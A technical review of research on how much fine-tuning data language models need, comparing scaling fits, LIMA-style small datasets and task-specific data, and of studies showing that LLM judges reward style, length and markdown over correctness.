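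The main experiments used three base models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Raghavendra and colleagues avoided the developers' own chat versions because these had probably already had a lot of training on the same tasks. They fine-tuned each model on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or until the dataset ran out, going through the data three times. They tested every model zero-shot, so that solved examples in the prompt would not add to the score. There were four tasks:

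- For mathematics, they trained on the 7,500 or so training problems of GSM8K, in a version that breaks each solution into smaller questions, and tested on GSM8K.
- For multi-hop questions, which require combining two facts, they trained on 2,700 questions from a dataset called SubQA and tested on 100 others.
- For coding, they trained on 10,000 exercises and tested on HumanEval+, which has the same 164 tasks as HumanEval but more unit tests.
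- For instruction following, they trained on 5,000 examples from Conifer or 15,000 from Dolly, and tested on IFEval.

One multi-hop question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model has to work out that the actress was Shirley Temple and then recall that she became Chief of Protocol. GPT-4o graded these answers against a key, since a correct answer might use different words. (The training response printed in the paper ends with "Chief of Staff", which contradicts its own key.)

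### A curve for each task

The formula is

P = aD^(1/b),

where P is accuracy in per cent, D is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and task. Doubling the data multiplies accuracy by 2^(1/b), wherever one starts. A larger b therefore means a flatter curve.

For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. With 100 examples, D^(1/b) is 1.82, and 19.47 × 1.82 gives an accuracy of 35.5%. The table lists this model's accuracy on each task according to the fitted curves, which can differ from the measured scores.

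| Test and training data | b | Relative gain per doubling | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7.66 | 9.5% | 35.5% | 48.0% | 62.4% (7,500) |
| SubQA | 7.77 | 9.3% | 20.9% | 28.1% | 31.9% (2,700) |
| HumanEval+ | 23.43 | 3.0% | 33.0% | 36.4% | 40.2% (10,000) |
| IFEval, Conifer data | 11.90 | 6.0% | 45.7% | 55.5% | 63.5% (5,000) |
| IFEval, Dolly data | 21.12 | 3.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% | 48.8% (15,000) |

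The mathematics curve is still rising at 7,500 examples, but each additional example adds less. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds 12.5 points, and the next 6,500 examples add 14.4.

The coding curve rises so slowly that the benchmark can barely measure the gains. Doubling the data from 1,000 to 2,000 examples adds about one point, which is less than two of the 164 tasks. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 adds only 7 points, about the same as the 95% margin of error on a single score. A researcher who compared 1,000 coding examples with 2,000 would report a plateau even if the formula were exactly right.

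The choice of base model mattered more than the amount of data. According to the fitted curves, Llama-3-8B scores higher on GSM8K after 100 examples than Llama-2-7B does after 7,500 (35.5% against 21.5%). Raghavendra and colleagues observe that the curves for different models never cross, so a better base model stays ahead at every amount of data. This part of their results supports LIMA's emphasis on pre-training.

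### A thousand examples from LIMA or from the task

Raghavendra and colleagues also compared the two ways of scoring. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples from GSM8K or SubQA. They measured each model's accuracy, then had GPT-4o choose between the answers using the instructions from the LIMA paper.

| | GSM8K | SubQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tuned on LIMA | 14.7% | 21% |
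| Accuracy, tuned on the task | 46.5% | 36% |
| GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned model | 84.4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o preferred the task-tuned model | 0.24% | 57% |
| Neither | 14.2% | 23% |

On GSM8K, one model was less than a third as accurate as the other but won almost every comparison that didn't end in a tie. The reported preferences for GSM8K add up to 98.8%, but the missing 1.2 points are far too few to change this result.

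If both measures cover the same set of answers, these figures also show that GPT-4o preferred a wrong answer to a correct one on at least 16.2% of the problems, or more than 200. The task-tuned model was right and the LIMA-tuned model wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems (46.5 minus 14.7). GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answer on all but at most 15.6% of the problems, which leaves at least 16.2% (31.8 minus 15.6) where it chose the wrong answer over the correct one.

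The task-tuned model's style probably put it at a disadvantage. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The training solution has two steps, one for May's sales and one for the total. Each step is a question followed by two asterisks and a short calculation, and the solution ends with four hash signs and the number 72. A chatbot user might well find this unfriendly. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the result to GPT-4o favoring chatbot-style answers, though the comparison can't show whether tone, length or layout mattered most. GPT-4o also had no reference solution, and Zheng and colleagues had found that providing one greatly reduced a judge's errors on mathematics.

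On the multi-hop questions, GPT-4o's preferences agreed with accuracy. The task-tuned model's answers looked much more like normal replies here, with "Let's answer this step-by-step" followed by two short facts and a conclusion. GPT-4o could also check facts of this kind from memory. The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence because GPT-4o also graded the accuracy, although it had the answer key when it did. With only 100 questions, the 15-point difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the difference is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

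The judge preferred the less accurate model on GSM8K but the more accurate one on SubQA. Both tests used the same judge, base model and LIMA examples, so the reversal must come from the task and the style of its training data. Someone who saw only the two win rates could not tell which one matched accuracy.

The accuracy figures are also biased, because GSM8K's training problems resemble its test problems far more than anything in LIMA does. The LIMA-tuned model was never trained to end with a number in the expected place, so the scoring script may have missed some of its correct answers. Part of the 31.8-point gap could therefore come from differences in answer format.

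### Errors of format and errors of reasoning

Raghavendra and colleagues examined the wrong answers of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B to find out how much of the improvement was due to format. They did this before tuning, after 100 examples, after 1,000 and after the full training set. GPT-4o checked each wrong answer for formatting errors, then separately for reasoning errors and, in mathematics, arithmetic errors. A mathematics answer could have all three.

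Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and changed little after that. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training data grew. Someone who glanced at the answers of a model trained on 100 examples might think it had learned the task, because the answers were formatted correctly even when they were wrong.

Raghavendra and colleagues also report that for Llama-3-8B the number of reasoning errors closely tracks the total number of mistakes, with an r² of 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 on multi-hop questions. (An r² of 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a straight line.) For format errors, the figures are 0.93 and 0.83. The researchers take this as evidence that better reasoning drives the improvement.

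The correlations are weak evidence for that. Each one rests on only four amounts of training data, and when four points mostly move in the same direction, 0.93 and 0.98 are hardly different. The close match for reasoning errors is also nearly guaranteed, because GPT-4o looked only at wrong answers. A wrong answer to a word problem almost always contains a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic, so fewer wrong answers mean fewer reasoning errors, whatever caused the improvement.

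After 100 examples, Llama-3-8B mostly used the right format but, according to the fitted curve, still got almost two thirds of the problems wrong. Training on the rest of the data raised its accuracy by another 27 points, and little of that gain can have come from learning the format. This counts against the claim that fine-tuning teaches only a format.

Higher accuracy after tuning doesn't necessarily mean that the model acquired a new ability. The base model may already have been able to solve many of these problems on some attempts, and tuning may have made it do so more reliably. Including solved examples in the prompt might have produced part of the same improvement. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this possibility when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

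### News from after the training cutoff

Another experiment tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's pre-training data ended in March 2023, and wrote two questions about each to make a set called Facts100. For example, Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question asks which artist had the most streamed song. The multi-hop question asks who that artist's father is, so the model has to combine the news with an older fact, that her father is Billy Ray Cyrus.

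The experiment compared the base model with a copy tuned on SubQA questions, which contain no news from after the cutoff. In this version of SubQA, each answer begins by recalling the relevant fact. Both models then received the news in several ways. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| How the model received the news | Base, direct | Base, multi-hop | Tuned on SubQA, direct | Tuned on SubQA, multi-hop |
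|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Training on the text of the events | 35 | 16 | 34 | 39 |
| Training on the direct questions and answers | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| The event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |
| Training on the questions, and the event in the prompt | 100 | 51 | 100 | 71 |

Fine-tuning can add facts. Training on questions and answers raised the base model's score on direct questions from 8% to 65%, but the model had trained on these same questions, so the score measures how well it memorised them. On multi-hop questions, which were new to the model, the score rose by 25 points. Training on the plain text of the events worked much less well, which agrees with the later finding by Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab that question-and-answer pairs teach facts better than articles do.

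Raghavendra and colleagues emphasise that the model tuned on SubQA learned the news better and made better use of it. The last row gives the cleanest comparison. Both models had the event in the prompt and answered every direct question correctly, but the tuned model answered 71% of the multi-hop questions correctly and the other only 51%. The margin of error on that difference is about 13 points. Training on earlier multi-hop questions had apparently made the model more likely to take the second step.

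Other results in the table suggest that the base model often failed because it had trouble answering questions at all. With the event in its prompt, it answered only 49% of the direct questions correctly, although the prompt contained the answer. The score of 32% before either model received any news is also odd, because tuning on SubQA can't have taught the model about events after March 2023. The tuned model must have been guessing better or using things the base model already knew. Some of the events may have been predictable, and some may have been in the pre-training data after all.

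Chat tuning without any multi-hop training examples also helped. A copy of the base model tuned on LIMA's examples answered 48% of the multi-hop questions correctly with the event in its prompt, compared with 34% for the base model. This 14-point gain is more than a third of the gap between 34% and 71%, but with 100 questions it is only just larger than its margin of error. Part of the apparent improvement in reasoning in this experiment may therefore come from the model simply learning to answer the question.

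Even after training on the news, the models also invented details. They recalled events before answering, and GPT-4o found many errors in what they recalled. The model tuned on SubQA made fewer errors, and including the event in the prompt reduced them further.

### How well the formula holds

The formula can describe only the middle of the range because a power law, unlike accuracy, has no floor or ceiling. When D is 0, it gives an accuracy of zero, although an untuned base model usually gets some answers right. The curve for Llama-3-8B on mathematics passes 100% at about 280,000 examples.

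Even there, the fitted power law is hard to distinguish from a logarithmic curve, in which accuracy rises by the same number of points with every doubling of the dataset. If the two curves met at 100 and at 7,500 examples, they would never be more than 1.9 points apart between those sizes, less than the 2.7-point sampling margin on a GSM8K score near 50%. They separate only well beyond the data, and at 100,000 examples the power law predicts 88% and the logarithmic curve 79%.

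Others have described similar data with logarithms. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that GSM8K accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the same training set. *MuggleMath* (2023) fitted logarithms to scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The fits explained 99.2% of the variation between 7,500 and 37,500 examples and 98.5% between 82,500 and 307,500, but the slope rose from 2.45 in the lower range to 6.33 in the higher one. Although the first fit was close, extending it would have badly underestimated the gains from more data.

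The constants are also uncertain. Each curve is fitted to about five dataset sizes at most, and Raghavendra and colleagues report a and b without error margins. They also give two sets of constants for Llama-3-8B on mathematics, 19.47 and 7.66 in one place and 18.18 and 7.28 in another, without explaining the difference. The two curves give similar accuracies within the range of the data, 48% and 47% at 1,000 examples. A lower starting point and a steeper slope largely cancel out, so neither constant is known precisely.

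The multi-hop curve is the least reliable. It gives 28% for Llama-3-8B at 1,000 examples, while the model in the comparison with LIMA, also tuned on 1,000 examples, scored 36%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on that score is more than 9 points, so the mismatch doesn't contradict the curve, but a test of that size provides little information about the curve's shape.

### The same data with a different recipe

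A more serious problem is that the curve depends heavily on how researchers train and test the model. Yuan and colleagues used the same GSM8K problems and three of the same base models but got very different results. The table compares their measured scores for the smallest and largest of these models with the fitted curves from Raghavendra and colleagues, calculated using the constants from Raghavendra and colleagues' study of model size.

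| GSM8K accuracy | About 930 examples | About 7,500 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, fitted by Raghavendra and colleagues | 15% | 21% | 6 points |
| Llama-2-7B, measured by Yuan and colleagues | 21.8% | 41.6% | 19.8 points |
| Llama-2-70B, fitted by Raghavendra and colleagues | 60% | 81% | 21 points |
| Llama-2-70B, measured by Yuan and colleagues | 57.8% | 63.2% | 5.4 points |

Raghavendra and colleagues find that their larger model gains far more from extra data, and conclude that larger models make better use of additional examples. Yuan and colleagues find that the larger model gains far less and conclude that better models benefit less, as the results from Dong and colleagues also suggest. An inaccurate 70B curve may explain the conflict, since Raghavendra and colleagues limited the number of training runs at that size because of their cost.

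The recipes differed in several ways. Yuan and colleagues used a higher learning rate, which makes each weight update larger, and always took the model's most probable next token. Raghavendra and colleagues sampled tokens with some randomness and penalized repetition, which might hurt arithmetic because solutions often have to repeat a number. Neither study isolates the cause. Still, the law's prediction for a given model and dataset can be off by half, so it describes a particular training setup more than the model.

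The number of updates also varied with dataset size, which could affect the shape of the curve. Raghavendra and colleagues always made three passes through the data, so larger datasets also meant longer training. For the 8B model, they used batches of 2 examples for the smallest dataset, 8 for datasets of up to 1,000 examples and 16 for larger ones. This comes to about 150 updates with 100 examples, 375 with 1,000 and 1,400 with 7,500. They had found that batch size made a big difference with small datasets, so it was reasonable to choose it separately for each range. But the results don't show whether accuracy rose because the model had more examples or because it had more training.

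Yuan and colleagues separated the effect of more different examples from the effect of more training updates by giving every model about 175 updates. They trained for three passes on the full dataset, six on half of it, twelve on a quarter, and so on, up to 96 passes on one thirty-second. Llama-2-7B's accuracy still rose steadily with the number of different examples, from 10.1% to 41.6%, and the other six models showed the same pattern.

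Heavy repetition can damage a model, which would exaggerate this effect. On an eighth of the data, Llama-2-70B scored 57.8% after three passes but 38.9% after 24. Llama-2-7B was hardly affected, scoring 21.8% and 20.8%, so its rise to 41.6% with the full dataset must come from the new examples rather than from extra updates or less harmful repetition. That is good evidence for the main claim of Raghavendra and colleagues, at least for a weak base model and short solutions. The claim may not hold for long solutions, where *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating fewer examples worked better.

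### Training data that match the test

The curves also come from a favourable case, since most of the training data closely resembled the test data. The GSM8K and SubQA training questions came from the same collections as the test questions, and Conifer consists of requests with explicit constraints, much like those in IFEval.

According to the fitted curves, 1,000 examples from Conifer give a score of 55.5% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, higher than the 48.8% from all 15,000 examples in Dolly. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the difference to quality. But Dolly has ordinary requests, such as how to start running, without the rules about length or layout that IFEval tests. They also compared the first requests in Conifer's conversations with the last ones, which have more constraints and better responses, and found that the harder set produced a steeper curve. The harder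 requests are also more like IFEval's, so neither comparison can separate the effect of quality from that of similarity to the benchmark.

Training data can resemble a test without containing its questions. Raghavendra and colleagues checked for leaks by testing the GSM8K-tuned models on GSM1k, a newer set of comparable problems kept private. They found a similar upward trend, so the models had learned something that carried over to school word problems they hadn't seen. The paper leaves open whether training on one task damages performance on others, which matters to anyone building a general assistant.

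### Later attempts at a law

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) argue in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that no single law for fine-tuning exists, because the size of the base model, the amount of data and the number of trainable weights all vary at once. They fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four production tasks from companies.

The amount of data can be measured in examples or tokens. Average response length varied by a factor of about 20 across these four datasets, so a curve fitted to the number of examples may have a different exponent from one fitted to the number of tokens. The choice of measure also matters when comparing LIMA and GSM8K. LIMA's examples average about 750 tokens, far more than a short word problem and its solution, so the task-tuned model achieved higher accuracy with the same number of examples but much less text.

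When O'Neill and colleagues tripled the data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples, the prediction loss on held-out examples fell by about 20% on one task and about 8% on another. These figures were nearly the same for models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the benefit of more data depended mainly on the dataset. This is consistent with the very different exponents that Raghavendra and colleagues found for their tasks. O'Neill and colleagues had only three dataset sizes and did not try to fit a law to them. They cite advice that a fit over model sizes needs about five sizes, and even with six, they report wide margins of error on their exponents.

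Replacing extra passes over the same data with the same number of new examples lowered the held-out loss in all 30 comparisons. But a lower loss didn't always mean better answers. When the models trained on the same data for up to eight passes, the loss began to rise after about two, while a judge model's scores for the task held steady or improved.

A formula for loss can also include a limit, which the formula for accuracy lacks. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses

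L(D) ≈ C·D^(−β) + E,

where L is the loss on held-out examples, C and β are fitted constants, and E is a level that no amount of data can get below. The loss falls quickly at first and then levels off. On this account, LIMA's success with few examples and the continued gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found belong to different parts of the same curve. That seems a sensible way to reconcile them, but a formula for loss doesn't say how many more problems a model will solve.

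Benchmark accuracy is generally hard to predict. Most of the evidence comes from studies that vary the scale of pre-training rather than the amount of fine-tuning data, so it applies here only indirectly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks and found that only 18 showed smooth, predictable improvement as pre-training loss fell. Small changes in setup could also alter the trend. For example, accuracy on one test of commonsense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which differed in the number of answer options and in other ways. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarises other studies as showing that better-chosen metrics reduce such irregularities but do not remove them.

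van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, explain one reason why these forecasts fail. Small models often score near zero on a hard benchmark, so their scores contain almost no trend to extend. In one case, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest models in a family predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100% on a mathematics competition, and it actually scored 12%.

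Their solution was to make the benchmark gradually easier, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution. Even weak models then got some problems right, and accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. They modeled accuracy as an S-shaped function of both model size and amount of help, with a floor and a ceiling, and used it to predict the score with no help. Across several model families and three benchmarks, this reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The same approach might work for fine-tuning data, where the floor and ceiling would prevent predictions of 0% with no examples or more than 100% with many.

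In a recent experiment, a model's score levelled off early as the amount of fine-tuning data increased. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, trained Qwen-3-8B to compare two accounts of the same event and list the statements on which the accounts agree, those on which they conflict, and those that appear in only one. The F1 score combines the share of listed statements that are correct with the share of correct statements that the model found.

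| Training pairs | F1 on agreements | F1 on conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| None, zero-shot | 40.7% | 18.5% |
| About 4,200 (25%) | 57.8% | 47.9% |
| About 16,900 (all) | 60.0% | 50.8% |

A quarter of the data produced about 90% of the total gain. Between the last two rows, each doubling of the data raised scores by only 2% to 3% in relative terms, similar to the coding curve for Llama-3-8B. But 4,200 pairs is several times the size of LIMA's dataset, so these results don't show a plateau at a thousand examples either.

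In a later summary of this paper and a second one, Raghavendra similarly concluded that a small amount of fine-tuning gets a model to reason in steps, though not always correctly, and that further fine-tuning helps, but the gains are small compared with the cost of preparing the data.

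## SOS-Bench and what judge models reward

When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o compare two fine-tuned models on GSM8K, it chose the far less accurate one 84.4% of the time, but their experiment couldn't show which features GPT-4o was rewarding. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied what judge models reward more directly. They asked judge models to compare answers on five separate qualities, then altered answers in controlled ways to see which changes lowered the judges' scores most. They also assembled SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark), a large collection of tests with known answers, so that they could compare models' results on it with a judge's scores.

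### Five criteria and one verdict

The judging experiments used Arena-Hard, with an early version of GPT-4 as the baseline. Feuer and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions so that it compared the two answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. The table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores. The correlations are averages over four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

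| Criterion | What the instructions ask for | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Varied vocabulary and sentences, a friendly tone, no needless lists or stock introductions | 0.999 |
| Completeness | All the information the reader needs | 0.963 |
| Correctness | Accurate facts and obedience to the prompt's instructions | 0.881 |
| Safety | No help with illegal or harmful parts of a request | 0.727 |
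| Conciseness | No rambling or unnecessary detail | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give style and completeness far more weight than the other criteria, although the instructions don't rank the five. But the correlation for correctness, 0.881, is also high, so the judges must have given it some weight. Better models tend to make fewer mistakes and write better, so most of these scores would rise together whatever the judge rewarded. The correlation for safety may be low only because most of the models got nearly identical safety scores.

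The near-perfect correlation for style could also arise because the judge formed a general impression of each answer and reported it again under "style", the vaguest of the five headings. This seems more likely than the judge having followed its instructions, which define good style as avoiding long lists and generic introductions. Feuer and colleagues describe the answers of the top-ranked model, an 8-billion-parameter model that the judge placed above GPT-4, as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. A judge that followed its instructions would have marked those answers down for style. Human raters' general impressions also affect how they check facts.

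### Answers made wrong, short or sarcastic

Changing the answers is a better test than correlating the grades, because only one thing changes at a time. Feuer and colleagues made four altered versions of the top-ranked model's answers. For one version, the researchers edited the answers by hand to make one important fact wrong in each, for example by changing a condition that always holds into one that never does. GPT-4o mini wrote the other three versions, making the answers as repetitive as possible in one, as short as possible in another, and obnoxiously sarcastic in the third. The researchers told it to keep every factual claim.

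| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with no unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

The losses are relative to the original score, so a score of 40 would fall to about 35 with the wrong facts and to less than 2 with the sarcasm.

The changes differ in size, however. Sarcasm affects every sentence, while a long answer with one wrong fact may still be mostly useful. Some of the penalty for short answers may also be fair, since a heavily compressed answer can be hard to follow even if it keeps every claim.

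The judge may also have failed to notice many of the errors. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish a judgement error, where the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess an answer, from a judgement bias, where something irrelevant sways it. To save money, Feuer and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge, and it is poor at spotting mistakes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers labelled for correctness. GPT-4o mini matched the label on 67.6% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 96.4%. In Arena-Hard's usual procedure, the judge also writes its own answer first. The rewritten instructions omitted this step, so the judge probably caught fewer mistakes than usual.

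The 13% loss therefore probably reflects both errors the judge missed and errors it detected but penalized lightly. In both cases, a model loses little by being wrong. A more capable judge would miss fewer errors, but even a judge that detected every error could still strongly favor polite, thorough answers.

### Dataset size and the judge's score

SOS-Bench combines 19 existing benchmarks with 152,380 questions in total, in three groups:

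- World knowledge also includes mathematics, coding and reasoning. More than half of its questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.
- Instruction following has only 740 prompts, most of them from IFEval.
- Safety makes up about 85% of all the questions, covering harmful requests, toxic text and social bias. One of its tests, on dangerous knowledge, gives credit for wrong answers, so a model that knows less can score as safer.

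Feuer and colleagues used these tests to compare models tuned on public datasets of different sizes. Scores in all three groups rose with the size of the dataset, most steeply for instruction following. The exception was Arena-Hard, the only measure that relied on a judge. They conclude that a dataset's size and the variety of its prompts predict performance better than how its examples were selected, and present this as contradicting LIMA. The two results conflict less than that suggests, because LIMA's scores, which stayed flat as the dataset grew, also came from a judge model, and its grading scale didn't mention correctness.

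The comparison also can't isolate the effect of size, because the datasets came from different sources. Larger datasets also meant longer training, since each Llama model went through its data twice or stopped after 10,000 updates. The table shows the three datasets for which the paper gives full results, before and after a second stage of training. (The 95% margins are about 0.5 points for knowledge, 3.5 for instruction following and 0.3 for safety.)

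| Training data | Knowledge | Instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat, 200,000 examples | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then preference training | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Tulu, 330,000 examples | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, then preference training | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie, 450,000 examples | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then preference training | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

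Magpie has more than twice as many examples as UltraChat, but the model tuned on it scored 4 points lower on safety, and any gain on knowledge was within the margin of error. The best dataset also depends on the evaluation. After the first stage, the Tulu model had the highest score in all three SOS-Bench groups and the lowest on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard judge ranked the Magpie model first, although it was last on instruction following and safety.

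More data didn't reliably help, even when all of it was about the subject of the test. A model tuned on MetaMath's 400,000 mathematics examples scored 3.3% on SOS-Bench's mathematics questions, while one tuned on 106,000 human-written examples from Tulu scored 3.5%. Feuer and colleagues attribute such results to a lack of variety in the specialist prompts. Many of the mathematics questions also come from the top difficulty level of MATH, so a large set of easier problems may not have resembled them closely enough.

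The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. Each model trained on about 60,000 pairs. For Magpie, this raised the judge's Arena-Hard score by 22.8 points and lowered knowledge by 1.8 points, a small drop but well outside the margin of error. The only clear gain on the tests with known answers was a 5-point rise in safety. The change in instruction following was within the margin of error.

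Knowledge fell in all three cases, though Feuer and colleagues used the same set of pairs each time and tested only small models. Another method, ORPO, raised knowledge slightly on UltraChat but lowered safety by almost 5 points. Some of the judge's scores are also inconsistent. The UltraChat model before preference training scores 9.2 on Arena-Hard in one of the paper's tables and 4.36 in another. A discrepancy of that size could explain UltraChat's gain of 4.6 points, but not a gain of 22.8.

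### The thousand longest answers

Most datasets in SOS-Bench's main comparison are far larger than LIMA's. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) kept LIMA's dataset size of 1,000 examples but replaced its careful selection with a crude rule, choosing the examples with the longest responses from Alpaca's 52,000. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on these examples, most of which GPT-3.5 Turbo had given only middling marks for quality.

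GPT-4 compared the model tuned on long responses with one tuned on LIMA's examples, using 1,030 prompts and showing each pair of responses in both orders. It rated the long-response model better in 46.3% of cases and the LIMA-tuned model better in 28.3%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the long-response model's win rate was 62%.

LIMA did better on the knowledge benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues averaged scores on four tests: ARC (school science questions), MMLU, WinoGrande (commonsense puzzles about pronouns) and TruthfulQA (which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods). They left out HellaSwag because it contains some of LIMA's wikiHow articles, and GSM8K because all the models did too badly on it. The table also gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on a newer version of AlpacaEval.

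| Llama-2-7B tuned on | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 53.1% |
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 2.7% | 53.3% |
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 2.7% | 55.9% |
| Alpaca's 1,000 longest | 3.2% | about 54% |
| Alpaca's 1,000 longest, rewritten | 6.0% | 56.4% |

For the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo criticised each of the 1,000 long responses and wrote a better one. Its instructions suggested adding detail or bullet points. The model tuned on the rewritten examples came first on both measures, so both can favour the same tuning of a base model. Zhao and colleagues argue from this that fine-tuning can improve factual accuracy as well as win rates.

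The individual scores give weaker support to that conclusion. The TruthfulQA score rose from 39.0% for the untuned model to 49.6%, about four fifths of the total gain, while the MMLU score rose only from 46.6% to 46.8%. The model may have become more careful about popular myths without learning anything new. Zhao and colleagues assume that all their tuned models have the same factual knowledge, and attribute the differences to how well each one applies it.

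The researchers ran several checks to find out whether GPT-4 was simply rewarding length. Human raters told to ignore length gave the model tuned on long responses a 71% win rate over the one tuned on all of Alpaca, based on 425 votes on 100 prompts. With Mistral-7B as the base model, the researchers used prompts to bring the two models' answers to similar lengths (184 and 197 tokens), and GPT-4 still preferred the model tuned on long responses. Letting their best Llama model write longer answers increased the average length by more than a third but slightly lowered its win rate.

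These checks make it unlikely that length explains the whole advantage over Alpaca, but none of them involved LIMA. Zhao and colleagues note that the model tuned on long responses and the LIMA-tuned model wrote answers of similar length on the 1,030 prompts. On AlpacaEval, though, the first model's answers were a third longer, so length may have contributed to its win there.

One of the printed answers also shows how easily readers can miss errors in fluent writing. Asked for a five-day trip to Switzerland, the model tuned on long responses wrote an itinerary that Zhao and colleagues call accurate except for a famous local cheese that doesn't exist. But the itinerary also recommends a James Bond museum in Meiringen, where the museum is about Sherlock Holmes.

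### Length-controlled win rates

Length is the easiest of these biases to correct, because a program can measure it exactly. Dubois and colleagues developed a correction for AlpacaEval that estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer is

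p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), with z = Q + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + D.

Q is the general difference in quality between the two models, Δ is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The constant φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model, and D adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. The tanh function levels off, so the first few hundred extra words matter more than the next few hundred. The length-controlled win rate is the average of p over all 805 prompts with the length term set to zero.

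Suppose Q and D are both 0 on some prompt and the length term is 0.5. The regression then predicts that the judge will prefer the tested model's answer 62% of the time. Without the length term, it predicts 50%, so the apparent advantage comes entirely from length.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking GPT-4 Turbo to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. Against its own ordinary answers, its raw win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. The correction narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. The remaining penalty for concise answers may be partly deserved if they left out something useful.

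The correction can also make cheating possible. If someone cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters, the regression may attribute their poor results to shortness and compensate for it. Doing this to GPT-4's answers raised a win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues reduced the inflated figure to 12.2% by penalising large values of φ.

Across 38 models, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Closer agreement with Arena's human votes doesn't mean that the scores track factual accuracy better, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the voters may themselves focus on surface features. The correction covers only length, so it would not address the penalty for sarcasm, though Dubois and colleagues point out that one could add terms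 for other features, such as lists.

Judges can also favour their own answers. In a small test by Dubois and colleagues, this effect was usually smaller than the real differences between models. Claude 3 Opus, for example, preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own.

### Judge models in 2026

Most of these experiments used judges from 2023 and 2024. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five somewhat newer ones on pairs of answers with the same content. One answer in each pair used markdown (markup for headings, bold text and bullet points), and the other was plain prose. An unbiased judge should declare a tie. The table gives the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose. It also gives the equivalent figure for pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long.

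| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

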